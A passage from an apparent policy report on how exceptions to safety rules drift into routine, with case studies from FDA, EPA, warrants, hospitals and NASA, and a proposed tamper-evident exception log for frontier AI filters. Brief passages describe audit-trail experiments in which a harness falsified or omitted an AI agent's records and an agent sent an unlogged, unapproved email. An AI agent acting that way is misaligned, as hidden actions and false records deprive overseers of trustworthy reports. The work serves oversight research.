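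Some laboratories could have made their own tests. FDA does not normally enforce its approval rules on tests that a laboratory develops for its own use, but it required an authorisation for those that detected COVID-19. The emergency procedure therefore added a requirement for these laboratories, and many did not know that they could apply. In its defence, FDA says that no developer except CDC sent it data from patient samples until the end of February.

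From February 29, qualified laboratories could use their own diagnostic tests before applying for authorisation, and commercial manufacturers got similar permission in March. Of the first seven laboratories to do so, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with how they designed or checked theirs. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories.

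The standard of evidence also changed. Patient samples were scarce at first, so FDA authorised 59 tests based on artificial samples, made by adding material from the virus to human specimens. In May 2020 it began to recommend real patient samples. An auditor comparing two authorised tests would need to know which standard applied to each.

By September 30, 2021, FDA had authorised 412 COVID-19 tests and was allowing another 370 that it had not yet reviewed. A count of authorisations alone would have missed nearly half of the allowed tests. The agency named the unreviewed tests on its website, but it told GAO that it did not know whether anyone was using them, because it does not track how many tests developers distribute. By the end of 2021, it had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests. Without knowing how many people had used each test, it could not tell whether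 a test had many reports because it was unreliable or because it was widely used.

FDA officials told GAO that by autumn 2020 the risks of allowing unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. FDA had never set conditions for ending the policy and did not start to phase it out until November 2021. By then, 65% of the commercial diagnostic tests on the unreviewed list had been there for at least a year. GAO recommended that FDA decide in advance when such leniency should begin and end. FDA issued draft guidance in May 2024, but GAO still rated its recommendation as only partially addressed in its latest update, from February 2025.

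Neither GAO nor the inspector general judged whether FDA decided correctly on particular tests. GAO excluded that question from its review, and the inspector general did not verify the data that FDA supplied. The National Cancer Institute's laboratory results did not depend on the manufacturers' data, so they are better evidence of how good the tests were.

### Which authorisations are still in force

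By 2022 the FDA had authorised more than 600 medical devices for COVID-19, over ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined. Its main page on emergency use does not show how many authorisations the agency has revoked or replaced with full approval. An auditor would have to compile those totals from the separate product lists that the page links to.

| Product | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
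| Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for COVID-19 | Revoked in June 2020 |
| Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax COVID-19 vaccines | Emergency authorisations revoked |
| Remdesivir, tocilizumab and baricitinib | Approved for certain COVID-19 patients |
| Paxlovid | Approved for certain adults, but still under emergency authorisation for adolescents |
| COVID-19 tests and other devices on FDA's current lists | Authorisations end on December 26, 2026 |
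| COVID-19 drugs and biological products on FDA's current lists | Authorisations end on June 29, 2027 |
| Tests for Ebola, H7N9 bird flu and the MERS coronavirus, first authorised from 2013 to 2018 | Still in force, with no end date announced |

The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 expired on May 11, 2023, but the authorisations continued because they depend on separate declarations. The health secretary did not decide to terminate those declarations until June 29, 2026. The last device authorisations will end more than three and a half years after the public health emergency did.

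Some unapproved devices may stay on sale after December 26. FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explains that the agency does not intend to object to this if, by then, it has accepted the manufacturer's application for normal approval but not yet decided on it. This gives patients and hospitals continuity, but a list of authorisations in force will again omit some products that FDA allows.

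The older tests show that an exception can last for years when it ends only if an official decides that the threat has passed. The declaration for H7N9 tests dates from April 2013. In July 2024 the secretary widened the finding behind it to cover all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential. That may be sensible preparation, but such a threat may never go away, so the exception may become permanent.

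### Pesticide emergencies that come back every year

The Environmental Protection Agency limits how long its emergency exemptions for pesticides last. Federal pesticide law lets the agency permit an unregistered use, usually at a state's request, for an urgent and unusual pest problem. A typical exemption for a crop lasts no more than a year, but the state can apply again the next year for the same pesticide, crop and pest. For some repeat requests, the state can certify that the emergency is continuing instead of making the whole case again.

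Unlike FDA's open-ended declarations, a yearly limit at least makes someone reconsider the exemption. But if renewal takes little effort, an emergency exemption can become routine and be renewed every growing season.

States have to report how much pesticide was used under an exemption and how well the pesticide worked. EPA's pesticide office could count the exemptions it granted, but the agency's inspector general found in 2018 that the office had no outcome measures to show how well the exemption process protected human health and the environment.

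### One decision for many users

An emergency authorisation covers everyone who uses the product under its conditions, so FDA's single decision on hydroxychloroquine could apply to a million patients. The closest equivalent in AI is a decision to release a model before it has met a requirement, such as the permission a regulator can give under Article 46 of the EU's AI Act. A public letter with findings, conditions and an event that ends the permission would suit such a decision. It would be less suitable for exempting one laboratory from a filter, because publishing the reasons might reveal confidential research, and quite impractical for users' overrides.

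The FDA also normally rules on applications from others, whereas an AI developer that waives part of its own safety framework is approving its own exception. That decision would not be independent even if the developer published its reasons.

FDA could not recall every pill that the stockpile had sent out, and it let patients who had already started treatment finish if their doctors thought it necessary. An AI developer can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also count every request made under a waiver, whereas FDA had to rely on busy hospital staff to fill in a form.

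## Detecting when exceptions become routine

An exception that was well justified when first granted can still become routine, and reviewers who judge exceptions one at a time can miss the change. This drift takes four forms, each visible in a different record.

| Form of drift | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More exceptions | Weekly counts of exceptions and of all cases the rule covered |
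| Wider purposes | The purpose of each use, next to the purpose for which someone first approved the exception |
| Weaker reasons | The full written reasons for old and new exceptions, with the evidence they cite |
| Longer duration | Start dates, extensions, end dates and the date of the last review |

Weaker reasons for exceptions are the hardest change to detect, because reviewers' standards may loosen along with those of the people they review. An auditor could take reasons from the first and latest years, remove the dates, shuffle the reasons and ask reviewers to judge them all. If a smaller share of the recent reasons passed, the reasons would have become weaker.

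### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

American police who search a home normally have to leave a copy of the warrant, so the occupant knows about the search. A delayed-notice warrant is an exception that lets them search secretly and tell the occupant weeks or months later. Courts had allowed some of these searches since the 1980s. Congress wrote the power into law in section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, passed about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

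Since 2006, judges have had to report every request and the offence police were investigating. The table draws on the 2007, 2012 and 2016 editions of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, and on the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. It leaves out requests to extend a delay.

| Year to September | Warrants requested | For drug offences | For terrorism |
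|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 300 (72%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| 2012 | 5,606 | 4,321 (77%) | 34 (0.6%) |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 7,059 (77%) | 66 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | At most about 5% |

The written summary for 2023 lists only the three most common offences. Weapons offences came third with 5%, so terrorism cannot have accounted for much more than that, and the earlier figures suggest its share was far smaller.

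Critics treat numbers like these as proof that a power meant for terrorism has spread to ordinary crime, as Techdirt does in *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*. But *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) shows that section 213 covered any federal criminal investigation from the start. Members of Congress complained about this in 2001, including Jerrold Nadler, whose district contained the World Trade Center site. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the searches, acknowledged that such warrants existed before the act.

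The objection is largely right. Drug cases made up 72% of requests in both 2007 and 2023, so the court reports show almost no drift in purpose. But officials had argued for the law mainly as a way to prevent terrorist attacks, and its text allowed other uses. An auditor who compared later use only with the legal limits would miss this difference, so a log should also record the purpose first given for the exception.

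The growth in use is a better reason for concern. Officials had said that police would use delayed-notice search warrants only "when it really, really matters". Before 2006, judges probably issued fewer than 100 a year. Requests reached 19,666 in 2021, according to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2021*, then fell by 14% over the next two years. Judges refused only 73 of the requests made in 2023.

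Even this growth may not mean that police secretly enter many more homes. As Witmer-Rich explains, the reports also include warrants for reading emails, locating phones and tracking cars by satellite. Police once did much of this without a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court required warrants for emails, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a tracker to a car is a search. Investigators who used to track cars without a warrant now usually get a delayed-notice warrant. This raises the count, although the tracking has not changed and a judge now oversees it. Recording the kind of search would separate these cases from secret entries into homes.

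The reported delays show no steady trend in length either, averaging 75 days in 2007, 65 in 2012 and 84 in 2016. The statute allows extensions only if police show again that they need more time, and normally limits each one to 90 days (Government Publishing Office, 2024). In 2023, 75% of the extensions granted were for exactly 90 days, so the limit seems to work as a default, much as the 30-day limit does for wiretaps.

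Nobody can tell from the reports whether the reasons for secrecy have become weaker, because judges do not have to report those reasons. An auditor would need to read a sample of the applications to find out.

### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospital computer systems usually let staff open patients' records according to their role, so a nurse on a heart ward can see the records of patients there. But *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that clinicians need a way around them in an emergency. Many systems therefore let staff "break the glass", which means overriding the restriction, often after entering a reason. The system logs the access.

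*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. It found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

How often staff use an override and how many of them use it are separate measures, and they indicate different problems. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 staff logs 1,000 emergency overrides a week. If 20 people account for most of them, a reviewer should look at what those people are doing. If most are spread across 600 people, the ordinary access rules probably do not fit the work.

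Routine use also makes abuse harder to find. An employee who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity leaves a log entry that looks like thousands of others. If staff opened 50,000 records a month under the exception and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the hospital would need about ten full-time reviewers. Two minutes might not be enough to find out whether the employee was treating the patient.

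### Standing waivers on the Space Shuttle

NASA kept a list of Space Shuttle parts and the ways they could fail. If a part did not meet the agency's requirements and engineers could not redesign or replace it, officials could grant a waiver that let the shuttle fly anyway.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined these waivers after the Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The list had 4,222 items in the most critical category, in which a failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had waivers for 3,233 (77%) of them, and had left more than 36% of those waivers (at least 1,160) unreviewed for ten years.

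The missing reviews are more worrying than the number of waivers. A board member told TIME that many waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. But a waiver that was sensible in 1990 might not be in 2003, after the part had aged or engineers had learned more about it. The board did not trace the accident to an old waiver, but it saw the old waivers as a sign that NASA was not watching closely for changes in risk.

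The number of waivers also seems to have grown. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a count by the newspaper Florida Today of 1,672 waivers for critical systems on Columbia's last flight, twice as many as when Challenger was lost in 1986. That total is only about half the board's, presumably because the two counts covered different things, so the newspaper's comparison with 1986 is more useful than either total.

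In 1988, a committee that reviewed NASA's risk management after the Challenger accident found that decisions on waivers were subjective and lacked consistent criteria. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving that a design was safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch Challenger, which broke apart after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely, and over time the engineers came to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People notice something that should not happen, decide it is acceptable, and then use it as the standard for judging the next case. Nobody has to break a rule or conceal anything, so an auditor who looks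 only for misconduct will miss it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in how NASA handled foam that broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had struck the vehicle on many flights without disaster, and managers no longer saw it as a threat to safety. Two Shuttle flights before Columbia's last, a piece hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next launch, officials repeated their earlier assessments instead of analysing why the foam had come off. At the review for Columbia's flight, they did not discuss the strike.

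During that launch, foam hit Columbia's wing and caused the damage that later destroyed the shuttle. While the astronauts were still in orbit, the manager who chaired the mission team looked up the earlier justification for flying and admitted it was "lousy".

An auditor could have seen these reasons weakening by checking whether each one cited a new test or only the previous decision. A log could record the date of the latest evidence behind each renewal. If an exception keeps being renewed but that date doesn't change, people are probably renewing it out of habit.

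Drift can also leave gaps in the records used to detect it. NASA's problem database included a foam strike only if officials had declared it an anomaly. As officials came to see strikes as normal, they declared fewer of them anomalies, so the database understated the trend. A log should therefore record every event that meets a fixed definition, whether or not anyone finds it surprising at the time.

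The board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. NASA also reduced the number of waivers. Shuttle manager Wayne Hale said that removing outdated paperwork would help managers concentrate on real problems. That is a good reason to remove it, but the number of waivers could then fall without any part becoming safer.

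An expiry date on an exception would force a real review only if renewal required new evidence. US states do not always need new evidence to renew pesticide exemptions.

### Control charts and moving baselines

The number of exceptions varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. Manufacturers have used control charts since the 1920s to tell this kind of variation from a real change. A control chart plots each week's rate against a limit that the rate would rarely cross by chance.

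Suppose an AI developer's filter covers 2,500 requests a week and lets 50 (2%) through under exceptions. The standard deviation, which measures how much the weekly rate typically varies by chance, is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,500), or 0.28 percentage points. Charts usually put the upper limit three standard deviations above the baseline, at 2% + (3 × 0.28%), or 2.84%.

Now suppose the average rate rises by 0.03 points a week, which is less than one extra exception. If the developer keeps the baseline at 2%, the average reaches the limit in week 28. But many organisations compare each quarter with the one before. If the developer resets the baseline every 13 weeks to the previous quarter's average, the limit rises along with the rate:

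| Quarter | Baseline | Upper limit | Average rate in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00% | 2.84% | 2.39% |
| Second | 2.21% | 3.09% | 2.78% |
| Third | 2.60% | 3.55% | 3.17% |
| Fourth | 2.99% | 4.01% | 3.56% |

The average never reaches the limit, even though the rate after a year is 3.56%, or 89 exceptions a week instead of 50. Chance would probably push two or three weeks over the limit during the year, but the rate would usually drop back the following week, and a manager could easily dismiss each one as a blip. If the baseline were fixed at 2%, almost every week would be over the limit by the end of the year.

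Resetting the baseline makes the latest level of exceptions the standard for judging the next, much as NASA's managers did with foam strikes.

A cumulative-sum chart detects slow drift sooner because it adds up small increases instead of judging each week separately. Every week, the developer subtracts the baseline and a small allowance for chance from that week's rate, then adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. In a stable system the total stays near zero, but if the rate stays even slightly above the baseline plus the allowance for many weeks, the total keeps growing.

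A common choice is to set the allowance at half a standard deviation (0.14 points here) and the alarm threshold at five standard deviations (1.40 points). In the example, the first four weeks add nothing because the increase is smaller than the allowance. Week 5 adds 0.01 points, week 6 adds 0.04 and week 7 adds 0.07. The total passes 1.40 in week 14, when the average rate is only 2.42%. The ordinary chart took twice as long, and false alarms would still be rare with these settings.

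The cumulative sum's advantage over the ordinary chart is greater when drift is slower. If the rate rose by only 0.01 points a week, the average would take 84 weeks to reach the ordinary chart's limit, but the cumulative sum would pass its alarm level in week 31. A fixed baseline still matters, because this slower rise would not trigger either chart if the developer reset the baseline every quarter.

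Both charts work best when cases are independent. If one customer's software repeats the same request 200 times, the rate will jump without any change in how people use exceptions, so the developer might count that customer's requests as one case per week. Charts are also of little use for rare exceptions, so a company that waives three requirements a year should have someone review each waiver.

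A chart can show that a rate has changed, but not whether the original rate was acceptable. If hospital staff opened half of all records through the emergency route every week, the chart would look stable. Reviewers should therefore judge a sample of exceptions before anyone uses their rate as the baseline.

### When the rule needs to change

A rising rate of exceptions can be harmless. Suppose a hospital begins to share nurses between two wards, but its computer system still gives each nurse access to only one ward's records. Nurses will use emergency access more often because they need the other ward's records to do their jobs. Telling them to use it less would harm patients. The hospital should give the nurses regular access to both wards' records. Emergency access can then become rare again, which will make improper uses easier to notice.

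A reviewer can check whether a rule is badly written by sampling the exceptions that account for the increase. If nearly all of them are justified and have the same cause, the rule should probably allow for that cause. If they have little in common, or their reasons have become vaguer, loosening the rule would only make the drift permanent. Leaving a bad rule in place is also risky, because people who must override it every day may stop thinking about each decision, as users can with a coding agent's permission prompts.

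A long run without accidents is weak evidence that a rule is too strict. If NASA had rewritten its requirements to allow foam strikes, its records would have shown fewer departures, but the danger would have stayed the same. Fixing the tank was the better response. When a failure would be catastrophic, the reviewer needs tests or analysis showing that the excepted cases are safe.

After changing a rule, the developer should mark the date on the chart and set a new baseline. Someone who does not depend on the exceptions should approve the change, because a team could otherwise avoid every alarm by loosening the rule. For a filter, the developer can also keep running the old version on a sample of requests, without blocking anything, and record how many it would have stopped. This would show whether use was still widening even after the official count of exceptions fell.

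## Keeping a confidential log honest

A reviewer who charts exceptions or samples the reasons for them needs to know that nobody has altered the log. If the log were public, outsiders could keep copies and notice any change. But an AI developer can't reasonably publish its exempt customers' requests, which may contain private prompts, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If only the developer can read the log, the developer can rewrite an embarrassing entry or show an auditor only the favorable ones.

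### Surveillance orders that stay sealed

American courts have faced this conflict for decades. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 covers court orders for emails, phone records and phone locations, as well as wiretaps. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, called these orders a "secret docket" in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012). He estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 of them in 2006. The figure is rough because he projected it from a study of sealed cases and the records of a few courts. Congress required statistics on wiretaps and on devices that record the numbers a phone dials, but not on orders for stored emails or location data.

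It makes sense to keep a surveillance order secret at first, since a suspect who learns of it may flee or destroy evidence. But between 1995 and 2007, Houston's magistrate judges sealed 3,886 such orders "until further order of the court", and 99.8% were still sealed in 2008, though most of the investigations had ended long before. The judges had set no end date and almost never had a reason to look at an old case again.

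This secrecy also meant that higher courts rarely had a chance to correct a judge who had misread the law. People who were never charged did not learn of the surveillance, so they could not challenge it. Phone companies knew about the orders but had little reason to pay for an appeal.

Smith proposed blacking out details that identify the target and requiring a reason and a time limit for any seal. He also wanted courts to publish basic facts about each order, such as the agency and the type of crime. In his own court he began sealing orders for 180 days, with extensions if the government needed them. He told the blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) that very few location orders, if any, had to stay secret for more than a year.

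### Fingerprints, chains and trees

Publishing basic facts about a sealed order shows that it exists, but not that the order the court later unseals is the one the judge signed. A hash function can help show that the two match. It turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, there is no practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

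In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Suppose a developer's log records how many requests each of four exempt customers made: 12, 40, 7 and 25. A real hash is too complicated to work out by hand, so this example triples the previous fingerprint, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits. The developer publishes the final fingerprint, 30. Later, someone changes the second entry from 40 to 4.

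| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 7 | 35 | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 06 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 06 instead of 30 and knows that the log has changed. The developer could easily cheat this simple rule by also changing the third entry from 7 to 15, which would make the chain end in 30 again. A real hash function makes it practically impossible to find such a substitute.

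The chain is of little use unless someone else holds the final fingerprint. Otherwise, the developer could recalculate the whole chain after the change and show the auditor a consistent log ending in 06. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising AI agents' actions, acknowledges that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere can reveal that someone has rewritten the entire log.

To check a chain, an auditor has to go through all of it. A tree of fingerprints, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. The developer takes the fingerprint of each of the four entries, combines the first two fingerprints into one and the last two into another, then combines those into a single fingerprint and publishes it. To prove that the third entry is genuine, the developer gives the auditor that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the combined fingerprint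 of the first two. The auditor uses these to recalculate the final fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

This works for very large logs, because checking one entry among a million takes only about 20 fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that already use such trees to record billions of certificates that identify websites.

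A fingerprint can also reveal the entry it was made from. If an entry contains only a customer's name, an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all the likely names and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the entry before calculating its fingerprint prevents this. The resulting fingerprint, called a commitment, hides the entry until the owner reveals both the entry and the number. Anyone can then check that the two produce the same fingerprint.

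### A public ledger for secret orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) builds on Smith's proposal with a system in which everyone involved in a surveillance order posts to a public ledger that nobody can edit.

| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and at least the date its seal expires | Whether the order the court later unseals is the original |
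| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, and a proof that the request matches an order | Whether a judge's order covers the request |
| Company | A commitment to the data it supplied, and a proof that the data matches the order | Whether the company supplied only what the order covered |

The proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they show that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. For example, an agency could prove that the email address in its request matches the one in a judge's order while keeping the address secret. It could also prove that the address matches the one in one of 1,000 recent orders without showing which order, so a criminal could not work out which judge had approved the surveillance.

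A forged order would not match any judge's commitment, so an agency could not produce a valid proof for it. Forgery is a real risk. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

The system can also calculate totals without revealing any judge's figures. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another 4. The first splits 7 into three numbers that add up to it, such as 52, −31 and −14, and sends one to each of three appeals courts. The second does the same with 4, using −20, 9 and 15. Each court adds up the numbers it received, which gives 32, −22 and 1. These add up to 11, the correct total, though no court has seen either judge's figure. In the full design, each judge splits the figure randomly among 12 appeals courts, and the figure stays secret as long as at least one court keeps its share secret.

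In tests, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, roughly the size of the federal judiciary. Counting how many judges had issued more than a certain number of orders could take tens of minutes. Agencies' proofs took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create, and at most about a third of a second to check. The researchers simulated all the courts on one computer with random data, so the tests show that the calculations are fast enough, but not that hundreds of courthouses could run the system reliably.

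The proofs they tested also don't show that everyone followed the rules. A matching email address shows that the agency asked about the right account, but not that the judge had good grounds for the order. The system relies on judges to post every order. If an agency sends a company a different request from the one it posted, the company can report it. But if the agency and company collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot prevent this.

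Smith told MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where some of the researchers worked, that he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once it had moved beyond a proof of concept.

### Tamper-evident logs for AI systems

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents the AI system closest to an exception log. This open-source software records when an organisation trains, tests and deploys a model, along with its approvals and waivers. A waiver entry includes the person responsible, the reason, what the waiver covers and any limits. To protect private content, the software can store fingerprints of prompts and answers instead of the full text.

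The entries form a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the entries before it. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but a chain alone does not guarantee this. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on it.

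Adding a tree closed that gap but did not catch an owner who showed two versions of the log to different people, since each version was internally consistent. Only a published fingerprint exposed the deception, because just one version could match it.

This protection takes little time, storage or money. Recording an action took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one fingerprint for every 100 actions on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. A developer with a million exempt requests a week would pay about $23 a week. The developer could instead send the fingerprints to a regulator or timestamping service that everyone trusts. With either method, somebody could still change the newest entries before the next fingerprint goes out.

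*Agent Flight Recorder* can also encrypt each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives only three keys and cannot read the other entries. This protects other customers, but a developer that chose the three entries could choose harmless ones. The auditor should choose the entries after the developer has published the fingerprint and the total number of entries.

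The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not explicitly require the records to be tamper-evident.

### Unchanged entries can still be false

A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since someone published its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If an employee enters "vaccine research" as the reason for exempting a customer who is doing something else, the chain preserves the false reason just as it would a true one.

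Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain on the records of a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check, because the harness had falsified them before calculating their fingerprints.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. Another widely used harness, unmodified, left out some of the model's attempts to use tools in 19 of 28 runs.

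A second log, which the harness could not alter, was much more effective. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 changes the researchers had made to a set of records, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 software frameworks for agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that better fingerprints cannot reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In a second case, it also sends an unapproved email but doesn't log it. The logs and their fingerprints are identical, so an auditor who sees only them can't tell the two cases apart. One unapproved email can disprove a claim that a person approved every email, but proving the claim takes evidence from a record the agent's operator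 does not control, such as one kept by an independently run mail server. Auditors need the same kind of outside evidence to find exceptions missing from a log.

### Inspectors, redaction and delayed release

A developer could use simpler methods, with or without fingerprints. It could let inspectors with security clearance read the whole log, publish a version without the sensitive details, and release the full entries after a delay.

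| Method | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspectors | Checking whether reasons are true and questioning the people who gave them | The public has to trust the inspectors, who may see only what the developer gives them |
| Redacted publication | Outsiders can judge some of the reasons for themselves | The developer can remove embarrassing details along with sensitive ones |
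| Delayed release | Outsiders can eventually read the full entries | The release may come too late to prevent harm, or never |
| Published fingerprints | Anyone who later sees the entries can detect changes | False and missing entries go unnoticed |

Inspectors matter most for judging whether exceptions were proper, because nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether a laboratory's project is real. Fingerprints would let inspectors confirm that the log they read is the one the developer kept at the time. It makes sense to use both, especially since publishing a fingerprint takes so little effort.

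A developer may need to redact less than it expects. Smith found that many applications for permission to record the numbers a phone dials were mostly standard text, with a paragraph or two of facts about the case. Removing whatever identified the target would almost always have been enough to protect the investigation. A developer might likewise remove the customer's name from an entry about an AI exemption but keep the reason and outcome. If only a few customers are exempt, though, even a short description of the research could identify one of them.

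Delayed release needs a fixed date, or it may fail as it did in Houston. Even a legal deadline doesn't guarantee release. The government missed the one for the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling. If a developer published each entry's release date along with its commitment, outsiders could at least identify overdue entries. Some prompts about weapons may never be safe to release, but the developer could still publish who approved the exemption and what a reviewer concluded.

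### Deleting data without breaking the log

A log that keeps everything can help auditors but harm privacy. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that deletes the encrypted content of old entries, keeps their fingerprints and the decisions they record, and logs the deletion. The chain of fingerprints still works because the fingerprints do not depend on the encrypted files.

Deleting an entry's encryption key can have the same effect as deleting the entry's content, but only if nobody can recreate the key. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the system derives each entry's key from a key that covers a whole batch of entries, so deleting the individual key is not enough. Whether deleting keys satisfies EU privacy law depends partly on whether the remaining details could identify someone.

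Once prompts are deleted, an auditor can still count exceptions and see who approved them, but can no longer compare a request with its stated purpose. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default, so reviewers would have to judge a sample within that time. They could keep their verdicts and reasons after that, as long as they left out private details from the prompts.

Auditing is harder when a developer has promised a customer not to keep any of their data. Even the fingerprint of a prompt is a record of it, so the developer would need to explain in the contract what it keeps. It could count each customer's exempt requests and have a classifier check them as they arrive, storing only the results. Alternatively, the customer could keep the full conversations while the developer stored cryptographic commitments to them. An auditor could then use the commitments to check that any conversation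 the customer handed over was the original.

A customer with something to hide might claim to have lost the conversations, so the contract could make the exemption conditional on keeping them. But the developer still could not look for attacks that show up only across many requests.

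## How a log of safeguard exceptions for frontier models could work

A frontier AI developer could build an exception log largely from existing parts. AI companies use some of these, and researchers have proposed others. The rest are inferences from older records of wiretaps, FBI searches and emergency authorisations, and may need changes to work for AI models.

### What goes in an entry

Suppose a vaccine laboratory gets an exemption from a developer's biology filter for three months. The log entry might look like this:

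| Field | Example | Who fills it in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Biology filter, version 14 | Machine | Inferred from the FBI's search totals, which fell when a default changed |
| Model | Name and version | Machine | Proposed by Ojewale and colleagues |
| Holder | The laboratory, and the person who oversees its access | Applicant | Exists at OpenAI |
| Purpose | Developing one named vaccine | Applicant | Exists at OpenAI |
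| Approver | The member of staff who granted the exemption | Machine, from the login | Proposed by Ojewale and colleagues |
| Reason | Evidence that the project is real, and why it needs an unfiltered model | Approver | Inferred from FBI searches |
| Compensating controls | Two named users, with monitoring of their requests | Approver; machine confirms that the monitoring is on | Exists at Anthropic |
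| Start and expiry | July 1 to September 30 | Approver; machine ends access | Inferred from wiretap orders |
| Volume of use | 3,120 requests, of which the filter flagged 214 | Machine | Inferred from wiretap reports |
| Outcome | A reviewer found the sampled uses proper | Reviewer, with later additions | Inferred from wiretap supplements |

Software can fill in the fields that people are most likely to forget. People have to supply the purpose, reason and outcome, and a reviewer should check these most closely. The approver should write the reason before access begins. If the software cannot switch off the filter until the entry is complete, nobody can use the software to create an exemption without logging it.

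The filter should keep running for exempt customers, but only record the requests it would otherwise block. Anthropic had no such record of its contractors' traffic. A developer with such a record can count exception events, which are requests that the filter flagged and the model answered anyway.

### Separate tables for exemptions, overrides and waivers

Exemptions, overrides and waivers need separate tables because they differ in who makes them and how many there are.

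| | Exemptions | Overrides | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row for each | Customer, team or tool with a standing permission | Approval of a blocked action | Requirement waived for a model |
| Who creates the row | The approver | The machine | The responsible official, before the model's release |
| Extra fields | Past renewals, number of users | Time taken to approve, what the action did | Missing evidence, event that ends the waiver |
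| Denominator | Requests that the filter flagged | Actions that the system blocked | Requirements that applied to the model |
| Share to review | A sample of uses | A small sample | All |

The exemptions table should cover staff, contractors and internal tools as well as customers. It should also include any user who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts. If the developer logged that choice as an override, a month of unsupervised work would look like a single approval.

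The closest existing practice for waivers is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company commits to keeping its safeguards in line with what its risk reports describe, or reporting "noteworthy changes and deviations", including temporary ones. Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy and usually reports them afterwards, in the next risk report. A waivers table would list every deviation and the person who approved it beforehand.

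### A quarter at a fictional developer

Larkfield is a fictional developer whose biology filter covered 40 million requests between July and September. Sixty organisations had working exemptions and sent 500,000 of those requests. The number of organisations is realistic because by July 2026 Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations access to its restricted Mythos Preview model, in addition to its launch partners.

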